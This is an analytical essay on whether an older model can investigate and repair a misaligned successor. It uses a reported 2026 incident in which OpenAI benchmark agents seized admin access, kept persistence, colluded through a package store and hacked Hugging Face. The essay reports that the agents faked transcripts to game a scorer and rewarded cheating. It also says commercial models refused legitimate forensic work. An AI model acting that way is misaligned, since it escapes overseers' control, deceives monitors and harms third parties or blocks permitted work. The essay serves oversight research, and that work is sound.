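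The investigators first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models, which Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that safety filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So the team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company.

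With its help they reconstructed about 17,600 actions and decoded most of the commands and data that the agents had disguised, according to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. A plain search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets that the team found after undoing the agents' encoding. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours, while such work usually takes days.

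The actions were hard to review partly because there were 17,600 of them, which would take one person about 49 hours to read at ten seconds each. The reader would also have to decode them and work out which belonged together, and most had failed and led to nothing further.

The investigators also had some luck. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that the agents left encryption keys behind. Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. GLM-5.2 therefore had the keys to the disguised material and part of the attackers' record of what they did, neither of which an intruder that planned for an investigation would leave behind.

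### How far behind was GLM-5.2?

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If time horizons double every four months, GLM-5.2's horizon was 30% to 50% as long as a frontier model's. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the attackers may have been wider, because the research model that did most of the hacking was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face also ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, and compression usually reduces accuracy slightly.

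This gap evidently didn't prevent useful forensic work. Opus and Fable would presumably have done it better, but a model that refuses the task is no help. A developer that rolls back has the advantage of being able to switch off the filters around its own model, though not a tendency to refuse that training has built into the weights. Staff would have to test the predecessor on real attack logs beforehand, as Hugging Face advises defenders to do with any model they plan to rely on.

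GLM-5.2 was not a predecessor of the attacking models. It came from another company, so it had no special knowledge of how OpenAI's models behave. A real predecessor might recognise its successor's typical behaviour sooner, but it may also share its successor's blind spots or some of its faults.

People also did much of the work. More than 130 people signed Hugging Face's timeline in addition to its four authors. Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists, and OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike. Neither company has published a comparison of what the investigation would have found with and without AI, so we can't tell how much GLM-5.2 contributed.

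The agents also did little to make the clean-up hard. They did set up programs that restarted themselves, apparently to keep their access while they worked on their tasks. But OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers, and they sent destructive commands to Hugging Face's cloud service only in a test mode that changes nothing. A successor that wanted its changes to last would try to thwart reviewers and would run such commands for real.

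### Why Hugging Face rebuilt what it could not judge

Hugging Face reportedly rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered pieces of benchmark code around the network. These were harmless but closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. When responders couldn't tell whether they had found benchmark code or a real rootkit, they rebuilt the machine.

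The figure appears in at least two places, but they are not independent. iTnews took it from the *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Rob T. Lee, who gives the same figure in an article for SANS, a security training institute, co-wrote the post-mortem. Hugging Face itself wrote on 16 July only that it had rebuilt the compromised machines. The figure is still probably about right, because the post-mortem drew on a first-hand account from the company's response team, and Lee says the team reviewed the paper.

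Rebuilding so much on suspicion can be quite rational. Let p be the chance that a machine is infected, R the cost of rebuilding it, and M the cost of leaving an infected machine in use. Rebuilding is the cheaper choice when

p > R / M

If a rebuild takes 2 hours and a missed rootkit would eventually cause 2,000 hours of work, the team should rebuild any machine with more than a one in a thousand chance of being infected. If an investigator, human or AI, is right 99% of the time when it declares a machine clean, the remaining risk is 1%, ten times that threshold. In this case, a better model would save few rebuilds unless it were almost never wrong when it declared a machine clean.

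The post-mortem recommends rebuilding from clean copies rather than trying to reconstruct everything the attacker did. One reason is that the agents' logs contained thousands of lines of incoherent text, which investigators could mistake for evidence.

### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI did not notice the attack until it was over, though it had earlier warnings. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about activity in the research systems. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use knocked the store offline, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it.

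This time OpenAI took the store down, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they had used, and brought a rebuilt store online early on 6 July. The tests resumed the next day with the same models. Just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuild, agents got back on the internet through the new store.

A stronger monitor would not have helped much in June, since the responders already had the important facts and decided to let the run continue.

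Another alarm followed on 19 July. The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had used them. This is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible, which neither company had worked out from weeks of logs. Simon Willison highlights this discovery in his timeline of the incident.

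OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages, and started to rebuild the affected systems. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every job running a model from the research model's family, but on 29 July they found one more checkpoint still running.

A predecessor searching its successor's files could find working keys and instructions, and might use them if it has some of the same bad habits. Something similar happened on 19 July, when agents in a separate test found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator control. The two groups of agents ran on different models. Before letting the predecessor search, staff would be wise to cancel every key the successor could have read.

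### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards for these tests, and says they would have detected the activity as unsafe. It says filters would have flagged the hacking tasks themselves, and a second model that reviews risky commands would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on. In a new test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software that surround its models in products reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure by more than 99%. (OpenAI attributes this result to ChatGPT's set-up in one part of its report and to that of Codex, its coding tool, in another.) OpenAI also says that the monitoring of agents' reasoning it has since installed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

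The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. But OpenAI ran these checks itself afterwards, when it knew what to look for, and calls some of them preliminary. It doesn't report how many false alarms the systems would raise on ordinary work. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

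The benchmark exists to measure hacking, so a filter that blocks hacking tasks would have blocked all of it. The filter result is therefore little evidence of whether the filter could separate authorised hacking from the rest.

Somebody would also have had to act on an earlier alert. OpenAI has since changed its rule so that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. Under that rule, the responders in June would have been expected to stop the run.

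### When the records are false

Investigators depend on records, and the agents had tried to falsify their own transcripts (the logs of their reasoning, commands and results). They believed the scorer would read the transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran.

Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. All the fakes they saw were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed one word returned another. Setting up the trick left visible traces. But they note that careful fakes would have been harder to notice, so they can't rule out having missed some.

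This seems to conflict with OpenAI's report, which says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors see. The two reports may describe different records, or OpenAI may have missed some of the fakes. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publishing their own, so neither report resolves the difference.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the message board held about 1.2 million entries. The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of computing in six days and received more than a thousand pages of analysis, much of which they had to take on trust. They couldn't use the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI says only that its own review of millions of runs used its latest research techniques.

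GPT-5.6 Sol is in some ways closer to a predecessor than GLM-5.2 was. It came from the same developer as the research model but was less capable, and about 90% of the main set of transcripts it read came from the research model. It was an unreliable investigator that made errors that went unnoticed for some time, passed over important findings, and often accepted an agent's own view of what it was doing. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. They attribute some of the mistakes to their own instructions, and better instructions helped. So the capability gap was probably not the main problem.

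They also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. They did not catch it lying, but it had cooperated with the other agents in activity it knew was out of bounds, and reading about that cooperation might have encouraged it to cooperate further. A developer that has rolled back to a predecessor with no part in that activity avoids the worst of this problem.

One of their checks needed very little judgement. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A much weaker model could compare two records of the same events in this way to find gaps in one of them.

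### Replacing and repairing

Hugging Face mostly wiped machines, changed passwords and closed the openings the agents had used. Staff could do this without understanding all 17,600 of the agents' actions. They only needed to know which machines and passwords the agents might have reached, and they could include extra ones when unsure.

Repairing means removing the harm and keeping the rest, and for that somebody has to understand what the successor did. Almost anything can be replaced if the developer has recorded where it came from and is willing to lose it. Understanding is what it takes to save the good parts:

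| What the successor affected | How to replace it | What repairing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| A server | Wipe it and install a clean copy | Telling a rootkit from harmless leftovers |
| Passwords and keys | Issue new ones | Not needed, as there is nothing to save |
| A database | Restore a backup from before the first change | Telling false entries from true ones |
| Program code | Return to the old version | Knowing what each change does |
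| Training data | Delete all the examples it wrote, and any model trained on them | Judging what each example would teach a model |
| Research conclusions | Discard them and do the work again | Judging whether the experiments and reasoning were sound |
| People's beliefs | Not possible | Finding out who believed what, and changing their minds |

Replacing an altered system with a backup requires knowing the date of the first change, which is easy to get wrong. A backup made after that date may restore the damage. After the alarm of 19 July, OpenAI's investigators traced the agents' misuse of the package store back to the spring, so a backup from early July would not have been safe.

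Replacement takes more work further down the table. Reinstalling a server takes hours, while redoing six months of research takes about six months, or longer if the predecessor is slower. OpenAI did choose replacement in one case where it required a lot of work. When it stopped all work on the research model, it also stopped training and running the models derived from it, so it did not have to find out first what those models had inherited.

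A weak predecessor has the most trouble checking its successor's research conclusions. It can rerun an experiment from the recorded code and check whether the results match. But the successor may have chosen a misleading experiment, or left out others that gave the opposite answer. To notice that, the predecessor has to understand the subject nearly as well as the successor does. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, checkers did little better than guessing when problems were too hard for them.

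Changes to people's beliefs are harder to undo because nobody can restore a person from a backup. Suppose the successor convinced the company's engineers that one of their safety tests was unnecessary. The predecessor could easily use the records to list everyone who received that advice. It would then have to establish that the advice was wrong and persuade people who may have since repeated it to others as their own view.

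On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a case that falls near the top of the table. During a misconfigured test, Claude Mythos 5 had put a malicious package on PyPI, a public store of Python code, and the package had run on 15 outside systems. The owners of those systems can wipe them and change every password they held without knowing what the package did. Most of the work is tracing the systems and getting their owners to act, as with copies on outside machines. The case would become a repair job if one of the 15 systems had been used to build software for other people, because somebody would then have to check that software too. If the package sent any data out, wiping the systems would not undo the leak.

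### Reverting on suspicion

A developer can combine the two approaches by undoing every change that looks at all suspicious. In the earlier example, the successor made 6,000 changes to the company's code and three of them were sabotage. Suppose the predecessor reviews each change, and staff can set how easily it becomes suspicious. With invented but reasonable figures:

| Chance of flagging each sabotaged change | Good changes flagged | Chance of catching all three |
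|---|---|---|
| 80% | 300 (5%) | 51% |
| 95% | 1,200 (20%) | 86% |
| 99% | 3,000 (50%) | 97% |
| 100% | 5,997 (all) | 100% |

The last row is plain replacement. A weaker predecessor can reach the same level of safety as a stronger one, but it throws away more good work. If a stronger model had the same 97% chance of catching all three bad changes while flagging only 300 good ones, the company would have 2,700 fewer changes to rewrite.

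This assumes that the predecessor's errors on the three changes are independent. If all three use a trick it doesn't recognise, it may miss them all even if it flags half of the other changes. Later changes also tend to depend on earlier ones, so undoing 3,000 of them separately could break the software, and repairing it could take longer than starting again from the old version.

### A crude compiler that can check a sophisticated one

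Computer scientists have solved a version of this problem in a way that makes the weaker tool's weakness hardly matter. A compiler is a program that translates human-readable source code into a file of instructions a computer can run. Compilers are programs too, so people usually compile a new version with an older one.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how to exploit this in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A corrupted compiler can detect when it is translating the login program and add a secret password that lets the attacker in. It can also detect when it is translating its own source code and add both tricks to the new compiler. The attacker can then delete the tricks from the source, so that anyone who reads it will find nothing wrong. Recompiling that source with the corrupted compiler still produces another corrupted compiler.

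In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), David A. Wheeler worked out how to detect this with a second compiler. Call the suspect compiler A, its source code S, and the trusted compiler T. Writing T(S) for the file that T produces from S, the check goes as follows:

B = T(S)

C = B(S)

Is C identical to A?

In the simplest case, compiler A produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles S. B will not look like A, because T translates in its own way and may produce inefficient instructions. But since T translates faithfully, B does what S describes, and so does A if it contains no hidden trick. Two compilers that do the same thing must produce the same file from the same source. So C, which B made from S, should be identical to what A makes from S, which is A itself. If A contains a trick that is not in S, neither B nor C will have it, and C will differ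 from A.

The trusted compiler can be far worse than the suspect one. Suppose A compiles its own source in 10 minutes. If T is 20 times slower, the first step takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If B, the inefficient program T produces, runs 30 times slower than A, the second step takes 5 hours. The check then takes 8 hours and 20 minutes, but the result is the same as with a fast compiler.

But T must be able to compile S. If S uses even one language feature that T doesn't support, T stops with an error and the check can't continue, because there is no B. A compiler that can't compile S is therefore useless for the check, and any ability beyond that only saves time. On the three-part curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to their games, the rising section would be so steep that it is almost a step.

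Wheeler proved that the method works if its assumptions hold. Two of these are that the compiler gives the same output every time it runs on the same input, and that T does not contain the same trick as A. He demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small one that had been corrupted on purpose. The check exposed the corruption. In his earlier trial on a small C compiler, the files did not match at first because of innocent quirks in how that compiler handled certain numbers. A mismatch therefore calls for an investigation but does not prove sabotage.

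If the trusted compiler is too limited to compile the suspect one, a developer can sometimes use it to compile an older version of the suspect compiler, then use that version to compile the next. This resembles nested oversight, but the odds of success don't shrink with each step, because correct compilation preserves what the source code does. The source code of each intermediate version must be clean.

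### Where a predecessor could use the same idea

If the successor has been maintaining the company's compilers, the company can use Wheeler's check with a compiler that predates the successor, and the predecessor only has to run the check. Hugging Face made a simpler comparison of the same kind when it worried that the agents had tampered with the software it publishes. According to noze, the published files matched the digital fingerprints Hugging Face expected, so nobody had to read them.

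Something similar is possible for other work if the right result is simple to describe. In the earlier example, one of the sabotaged changes made the nightly backup skip a table. The predecessor can write a crude program that compares the list of tables in the database with the list in last night's backup. This would show which table is missing, even if the program were a hundred times slower than the successor's code, and the predecessor wouldn't have to find the sabotaged change among 6,000.

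This is weaker than Wheeler's check, because it tests behaviour only in the cases somebody tries. A backup that skips the table only on the last day of the month would pass a test run on any other day. Wheeler's method compares the whole file, so it exposes a trick triggered by a rare condition as readily as any other.

Even if the files match perfectly, the predecessor still has to check the source code. A match shows that the compiler does what its source describes, but if the successor wrote the sabotage into the source, the trusted compiler would reproduce it and the files would still match. Most of the 6,000 changes are to source code, and many have no simple description of the right result to compare against. For example, a change to how the company's software determines which customers to trust might be an improvement or might let an intruder in. The predecessor would have to read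 the code and judge, and the successor could use all of its greater programming skill to make sabotage hard to spot.

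## How far back must one go to find a predecessor that can be trusted?

A predecessor with the same fault as its successor is of little use for any of these jobs. An older version is more likely to be free of the fault, but it is also weaker. OpenAI faced this trade-off when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and the version it went back to was sycophantic too.

### Trust against strength

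An invented example shows how the two considerations combine. Suppose the gap between predecessor and successor grows by 30 Elo points for every month of the predecessor's age, and overseers have a head start of 200 points. A predecessor t months older than its successor then faces a task gap of 30t − 200, which the Elo formula turns into a chance of success. Suppose also that the chance that a checkpoint of this age is clean, meaning free of the fault, is

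1 − e^(−t/4)

This describes a fault that entered four months before the successor on average, but often more recently. The developer needs a checkpoint that is clean and also succeeds, so the two chances multiply:

| Age of the checkpoint | Chance that it is clean | Chance that it succeeds if clean | Chance of both | Chance of both if the gap grows by 60 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 22% | 73% | 16% | 15% |
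| 2 months | 39% | 69% | 27% | 24% |
| 3 months | 53% | 65% | 34% | 28% |
| 4 months | 63% | 61% | 39% | 28% |
| 6 months | 78% | 53% | 41% | 22% |
| 8 months | 86% | 44% | 38% | 14% |
| 12 months | 95% | 28% | 27% | 5% |

The chance of both is highest, near 41%, with a checkpoint about six months old. Any checkpoint between four and eight months old does nearly as well, but the chance falls to 27% at two months and at twelve.

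If the gap grows by 60 points a month, the peak falls to about 28% and comes at three to four months. Faster progress therefore favours a newer checkpoint, which the developer has less reason to trust. At three and a half months, there is still a 42% chance that the predecessor has the fault.

The calculation treats all failures alike, but a misaligned overseer could do more damage than a weak one, for example by telling staff that sabotaged code is safe. If the developer considers a misaligned predecessor as bad as a successful one is good, and a predecessor that is only too weak as neutral, the best age for the predecessor rises from six months to nine.

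The 41% figure also depends on the developer having no idea when the fault entered. If the developer could always date the fault exactly and go back just far enough, its average chance of success would be about 61%.

### When did OpenAI's agents start to misbehave?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to date a fault, even with good records. OpenAI's incident report traces the agents' unsanctioned messages to 12 May, two months before the break-in. An agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, and left a note in the internal package store asking other agents to upload it. The next day other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. By 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet. During this period OpenAI trained the research agents that were active in July, and they had access to both the messages in the store and the internet.

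The same report describes two earlier events that could also count as the start. On 8 May, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried and failed to get online through the store. Agents had written their first file to the store on 20 April, according to the report's timeline.

OpenAI also reread its models' reasoning from past training. In one of the runs behind the research model, agents increasingly probed systems that were off limits. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. One agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original broke into where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward. OpenAI believes the improvised messages grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, where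 cooperating with other agents is useful.

When OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July, a checkpoint from just before the first note would have been ten weeks old, and one from before the first file would have been thirteen weeks old. In the invented example, the extra three weeks lower a clean predecessor's chance of success from 68% to 65%, which is a small loss for more certainty. Acting on the first signs would have helped more, because when an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May, a checkpoint two weeks old would have predated the first note.

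Even a checkpoint from early April might not be trustworthy. It may already have had some training with the collaboration tool, and OpenAI says that all current frontier models sometimes cheat to earn rewards. GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model, joined the same attack. A three-month rollback would probably have removed the worst of the behaviour but left some of the tendency.

### Do faults appear late in training?

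If faults appear only near the end of training, the last clean checkpoint is almost as strong as the successor, so the trade-off nearly disappears. There is some support for this from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested whether training on insecure code made GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, misaligned. It compared copies of each model trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. The open models completed 240 sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 0 to 10. GPT-4o became misaligned. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both of two training runs,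 and three others did in one of the two.

In each of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the latest checkpoint that was not measurably less aligned than its secure-code counterpart. On average, these checkpoints had already learned 93% of the task. Five of the seven had learned at least 90%, and the lowest had learned 75%.

The 93% measures skill at writing insecure code, not general ability. Training lasted only about 40 steps, so general ability probably changed little between the clean checkpoint and the final one. If a successor's fault came from a short final stage of training like this, the developer could go back to a checkpoint from within that stage or just before it, provided it had kept one, and lose very little ability.

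Schreiber and Goldstein's test for a clean checkpoint is fairly weak, because a checkpoint passes if its score is not statistically significantly different from its counterpart's. One fully trained DeepSeek model scored 1.34 points worse than its counterpart but counted as unaffected because its scores varied so much, while Qwen3-235B counted as affected with a difference of 1.02. So some checkpoints that passed may already have been slightly misaligned. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B also behaved much like the fully trained version when given prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, although the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did not.

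The result also depends on the task. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, after learning on average only 39% of the task. No checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the task was still aligned. Bad medical advice is much closer to the test's questions about harm than insecure code is, so learning the task was nearly the same as failing the test.

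In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found less opportunity to avoid misalignment by stopping training early. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew steadily as training loss fell. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, which vary the size of the training steps, and no schedule gave clearly better alignment at a similar loss. The two papers may not conflict, since loss can keep falling after a model has mostly mastered a task, and financial advice may be more like medical advice than like code.

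Zhang and colleagues also trained models on chemistry answers that people had written on a public forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some. So a developer can't reliably tell when a model became misaligned by finding when obviously bad data entered training.

Both papers studied short supervised training with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, except in the case of GPT-4o, where OpenAI does not disclose the method. The research model at OpenAI developed its bad behaviour during long reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. The behaviour grew over the course of a run, so I would not expect a checkpoint from just before the end to be free of it.

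### Searching the saved versions

Programmers often use bisection to find which change broke a program, and AI developers can do the same with checkpoints. They start with an old checkpoint they believe is clean and test the one halfway between it and the successor. If that checkpoint has the fault, they search the earlier half next, and if it doesn't, the later half. Each test halves the number of candidates, so searching about 90 checkpoints, roughly what the K2 team's policy would leave from its largest run, would take seven tests.

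Staff should first run the test on the misaligned successor. If the successor passes, the test can't detect the fault, and staff would end the search by declaring the newest checkpoint clean.

Even a good test can let the search end at a faulty checkpoint. Suppose a test detects the fault in nine out of ten faulty checkpoints, and four of the seven checkpoints it is used on are faulty. After a single miss, the search continues among later checkpoints, all of which are faulty. The chance of no misses is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so about a third of searches would end at a faulty checkpoint. Running the test three times on each checkpoint would reduce that share to less than 1%, but only if the misses are independent. Repeating the test doesn't help if it never creates the situation that brings out the fault.

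OpenAI's agents misbehaved mostly in particular situations. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 22% of the benchmark that no model has ever solved. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to use the board. The same model might well have passed a quick test made of solvable tasks.

A fault that grows gradually causes a different error. The search finds the point when the fault became strong enough to detect, which may be long after it began. The developer can allow for this by going back somewhat further than that point. In the invented example, moving from a three-month-old checkpoint to a four-month-old one lowers strength by only four percentage points.

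A passed test should reassure the developer more the less often the test misses the fault. The four-month-old checkpoint in the example had a 63% chance of being clean. If it passes a test that misses 30% of faulty checkpoints, that chance rises to 85%, and the chance that it is both clean and successful rises from 39% to 52%. If the test misses 90% of them, the chance that it is clean rises only to 66%.

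Training records can help when new tests fail. OpenAI learned how the behaviour had grown by reading what its models wrote while working on actual training tasks, where they described their cheating openly. This requires a developer to have kept the records, and it would work less well on a model that did not write down its intentions. OpenAI now plans to test intermediate checkpoints for misalignment, including ones that only its own researchers use. The results would give a starting point for finding a trustworthy predecessor, but only for kinds of misbehaviour that somebody had thought to test for.

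### Will a clean checkpoint stay clean?

After a rollback, a developer may want to train the predecessor further, for example to teach it the successor's skills or to build a replacement from it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that testing a model's behaviour can't guarantee it will stay aligned after such an update, however many questions the testers ask.

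The proof relies on the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Its output equals its input whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, so no one can tell the two versions apart by questioning them.

Both models now take the same training step, which lowers each weight by 0.01 times the other weight. The first model's weights become 0.99 and 0.99, and its output falls by about 2%. The second model's weights become 9.999 and 0, so its output is zero for every input.

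Large models have so many weights that someone could, in principle, set them to make the model give a chosen forbidden answer after a harmless update. The number of answers someone can hide this way grows with the number of weights.

Bakman and colleagues then trained two small language models to be fragile in this way. Before the update, the fragile version of Llama-3.2-3B responded safely to 95% of the harmful requests in one test set. After a single training step on 32 ordinary examples, that fell to 9%, while the normal version stayed at 97%. When the update used mathematics problems, the fragile version still responded safely to 92%, so the trigger depended partly on the kind of data.

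The researchers built these models on purpose and don't claim that ordinary training produces them. One of them calls this unlikely in a post about the work, *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*. I agree that it is a minor worry for a predecessor that nobody has sabotaged. But milder problems do occur. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that stops a model from strengthening certain internal features. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but the misalignment came back with prolonged training.

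The simplest precaution is to leave the predecessor's weights alone and put new information in its instructions. If the developer has to retrain it, staff should repeat all the tests afterwards. They should also check that the successor has not altered the saved file, by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with one recorded before the successor had access.

### Shared blind spots

Even a very old predecessor probably shares much of its training data and many of its training methods with the successor, so the two may make the same mistakes.

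Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Simply counting how often two models are both right or both wrong is misleading, because accurate models agree often by chance. An older measure that they build on corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

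If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident the model is.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge many other models' answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge tended to favour models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

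A predecessor would therefore probably be too lenient with its successor's honest mistakes. Exam questions don't show whether the same holds for deliberate sabotage, but a weakness in code that the predecessor would overlook is an obvious place to hide it. Goel and colleagues also found that strong models learned more from weaker teachers that were less like them, so a predecessor's similarity to its successor is a disadvantage when the predecessor is used to retrain it.

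Leniency could also be deliberate, which Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out when GPT-5.6 Sol read the records of agents it had cooperated with.

### Inherited traits

The successor may have got its fault from the predecessor. Developers sometimes train one model on another's output, and this can pass on traits. Cloud and colleagues showed this in a 2025 experiment on what they call subliminal learning. They told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. If a successor picked up its fault this way, a rollback would restore the model that the fault came from.

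A reply, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this channel is unreliable. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on small open models, varying the size of the add-on that LoRA trains. The trait passed most strongly at intermediate sizes and did not pass at all when they trained all of the model's weights. A developer that trains its main models in full may therefore have little to fear from this effect. However, Cloud and colleagues also found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not publish how that training works. The traits in these experiments were also mostly harmless preferences, such as a favourite animal.

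Nief and colleagues found that the trait usually appeared only when the system prompt matched the one used in training. One Qwen model, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under that prompt but in only 1% under Qwen's usual prompt. This makes the trait less likely to cause trouble but easy to miss. Staff searching for the last clean checkpoint should test each candidate with both the prompts from its training and those it will have as an overseer.

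### A model from another developer

An unrelated model is unlikely to have inherited the successor's fault, so the developer doesn't have to work out when the fault began. It should also share fewer of the successor's mistakes than a predecessor would. If it is an open-weight model, the developer can run it on its own machines without showing its logs to a competitor, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

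The drawback is that the developer knows less about the model, because it has neither the training records nor long experience of using it. The model may also have faults of its own.

In the invented example, the best predecessor had a 41% chance of being both clean and successful. An outside model with a 90% chance of being trustworthy would do better if it were less than about 230 Elo points behind the successor. If the developer could be no more than 60% confident in the outside model, that limit would fall to about 65 points. GLM-5.2 lags by four to seven months, or 120 to 210 points at the example's rate of progress, so it would be a better choice than the predecessor at 90% confidence but a worse one at 60%.

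Unrelated models are also becoming less independent. Goel and colleagues found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Two strong models from rival companies may therefore share more blind spots than two weak ones did.

A developer can use both the predecessor and an outside model, and investigate whatever either one flags. If each catches 60% of the successor's attempts and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. If they miss the same attempts, they still catch only 60%, and the second model adds only false alarms. Staff can measure the overlap beforehand by planting the same set of faults for both models to find. A slightly weaker outside model that catches what the predecessor misses may be more useful than a stronger one that doesn't.

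## Why do researchers disagree about whether a weaker model is enough?

Even if the developer finds a predecessor without the fault, researchers disagree about whether it could correct its successor. Some point to problems where a weak checker reliably catches a far stronger cheater. Others think an AI much stronger than its overseers will find a way around anything they set up.

### Checking a product without computing it

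Optimists often start from the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A test that the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s is a clear example. Suppose the successor multiplies two matrices (square tables of numbers), A and B, and reports C as their product. If each has n rows and n columns, the usual method takes n³ multiplications, which is a trillion when n = 10,000.

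The predecessor can check C without repeating this work. It picks a list r of n random zeros and ones and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only n² multiplications. The test needs three of these products, so one round takes 300 million multiplications. The two sides are always equal if C is right, and they differ at least half the time if any entry of C is wrong.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the successor reports 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), the left side is (41, 93) and the right side is (41, 94), which exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), the wrong entry is multiplied by zero, so both sides are (19, 43) and the error stays hidden. Two of the four possible lists expose it. In a larger matrix, one random entry in the list multiplies the wrong entry.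 Whatever the other random entries are, at most one of its two possible values can hide the error.

Twenty rounds take 6 billion multiplications, about 170 times fewer than computing the product. The chance that a wrong answer survives all twenty is at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. This bound holds however intelligent the successor is and wherever it places the error, as long as it has to commit to C before it sees the random lists.

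### Asking questions of a stronger mind

In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover that may have unlimited power. For example, a colour-blind person can check that two balls differ in colour by questioning someone who claims to see the difference. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks whether she swapped them. A prover who sees colours can always tell, but one who is bluffing has a one in two chance of guessing right each time, and less than a one in a million chance of getting through twenty rounds.

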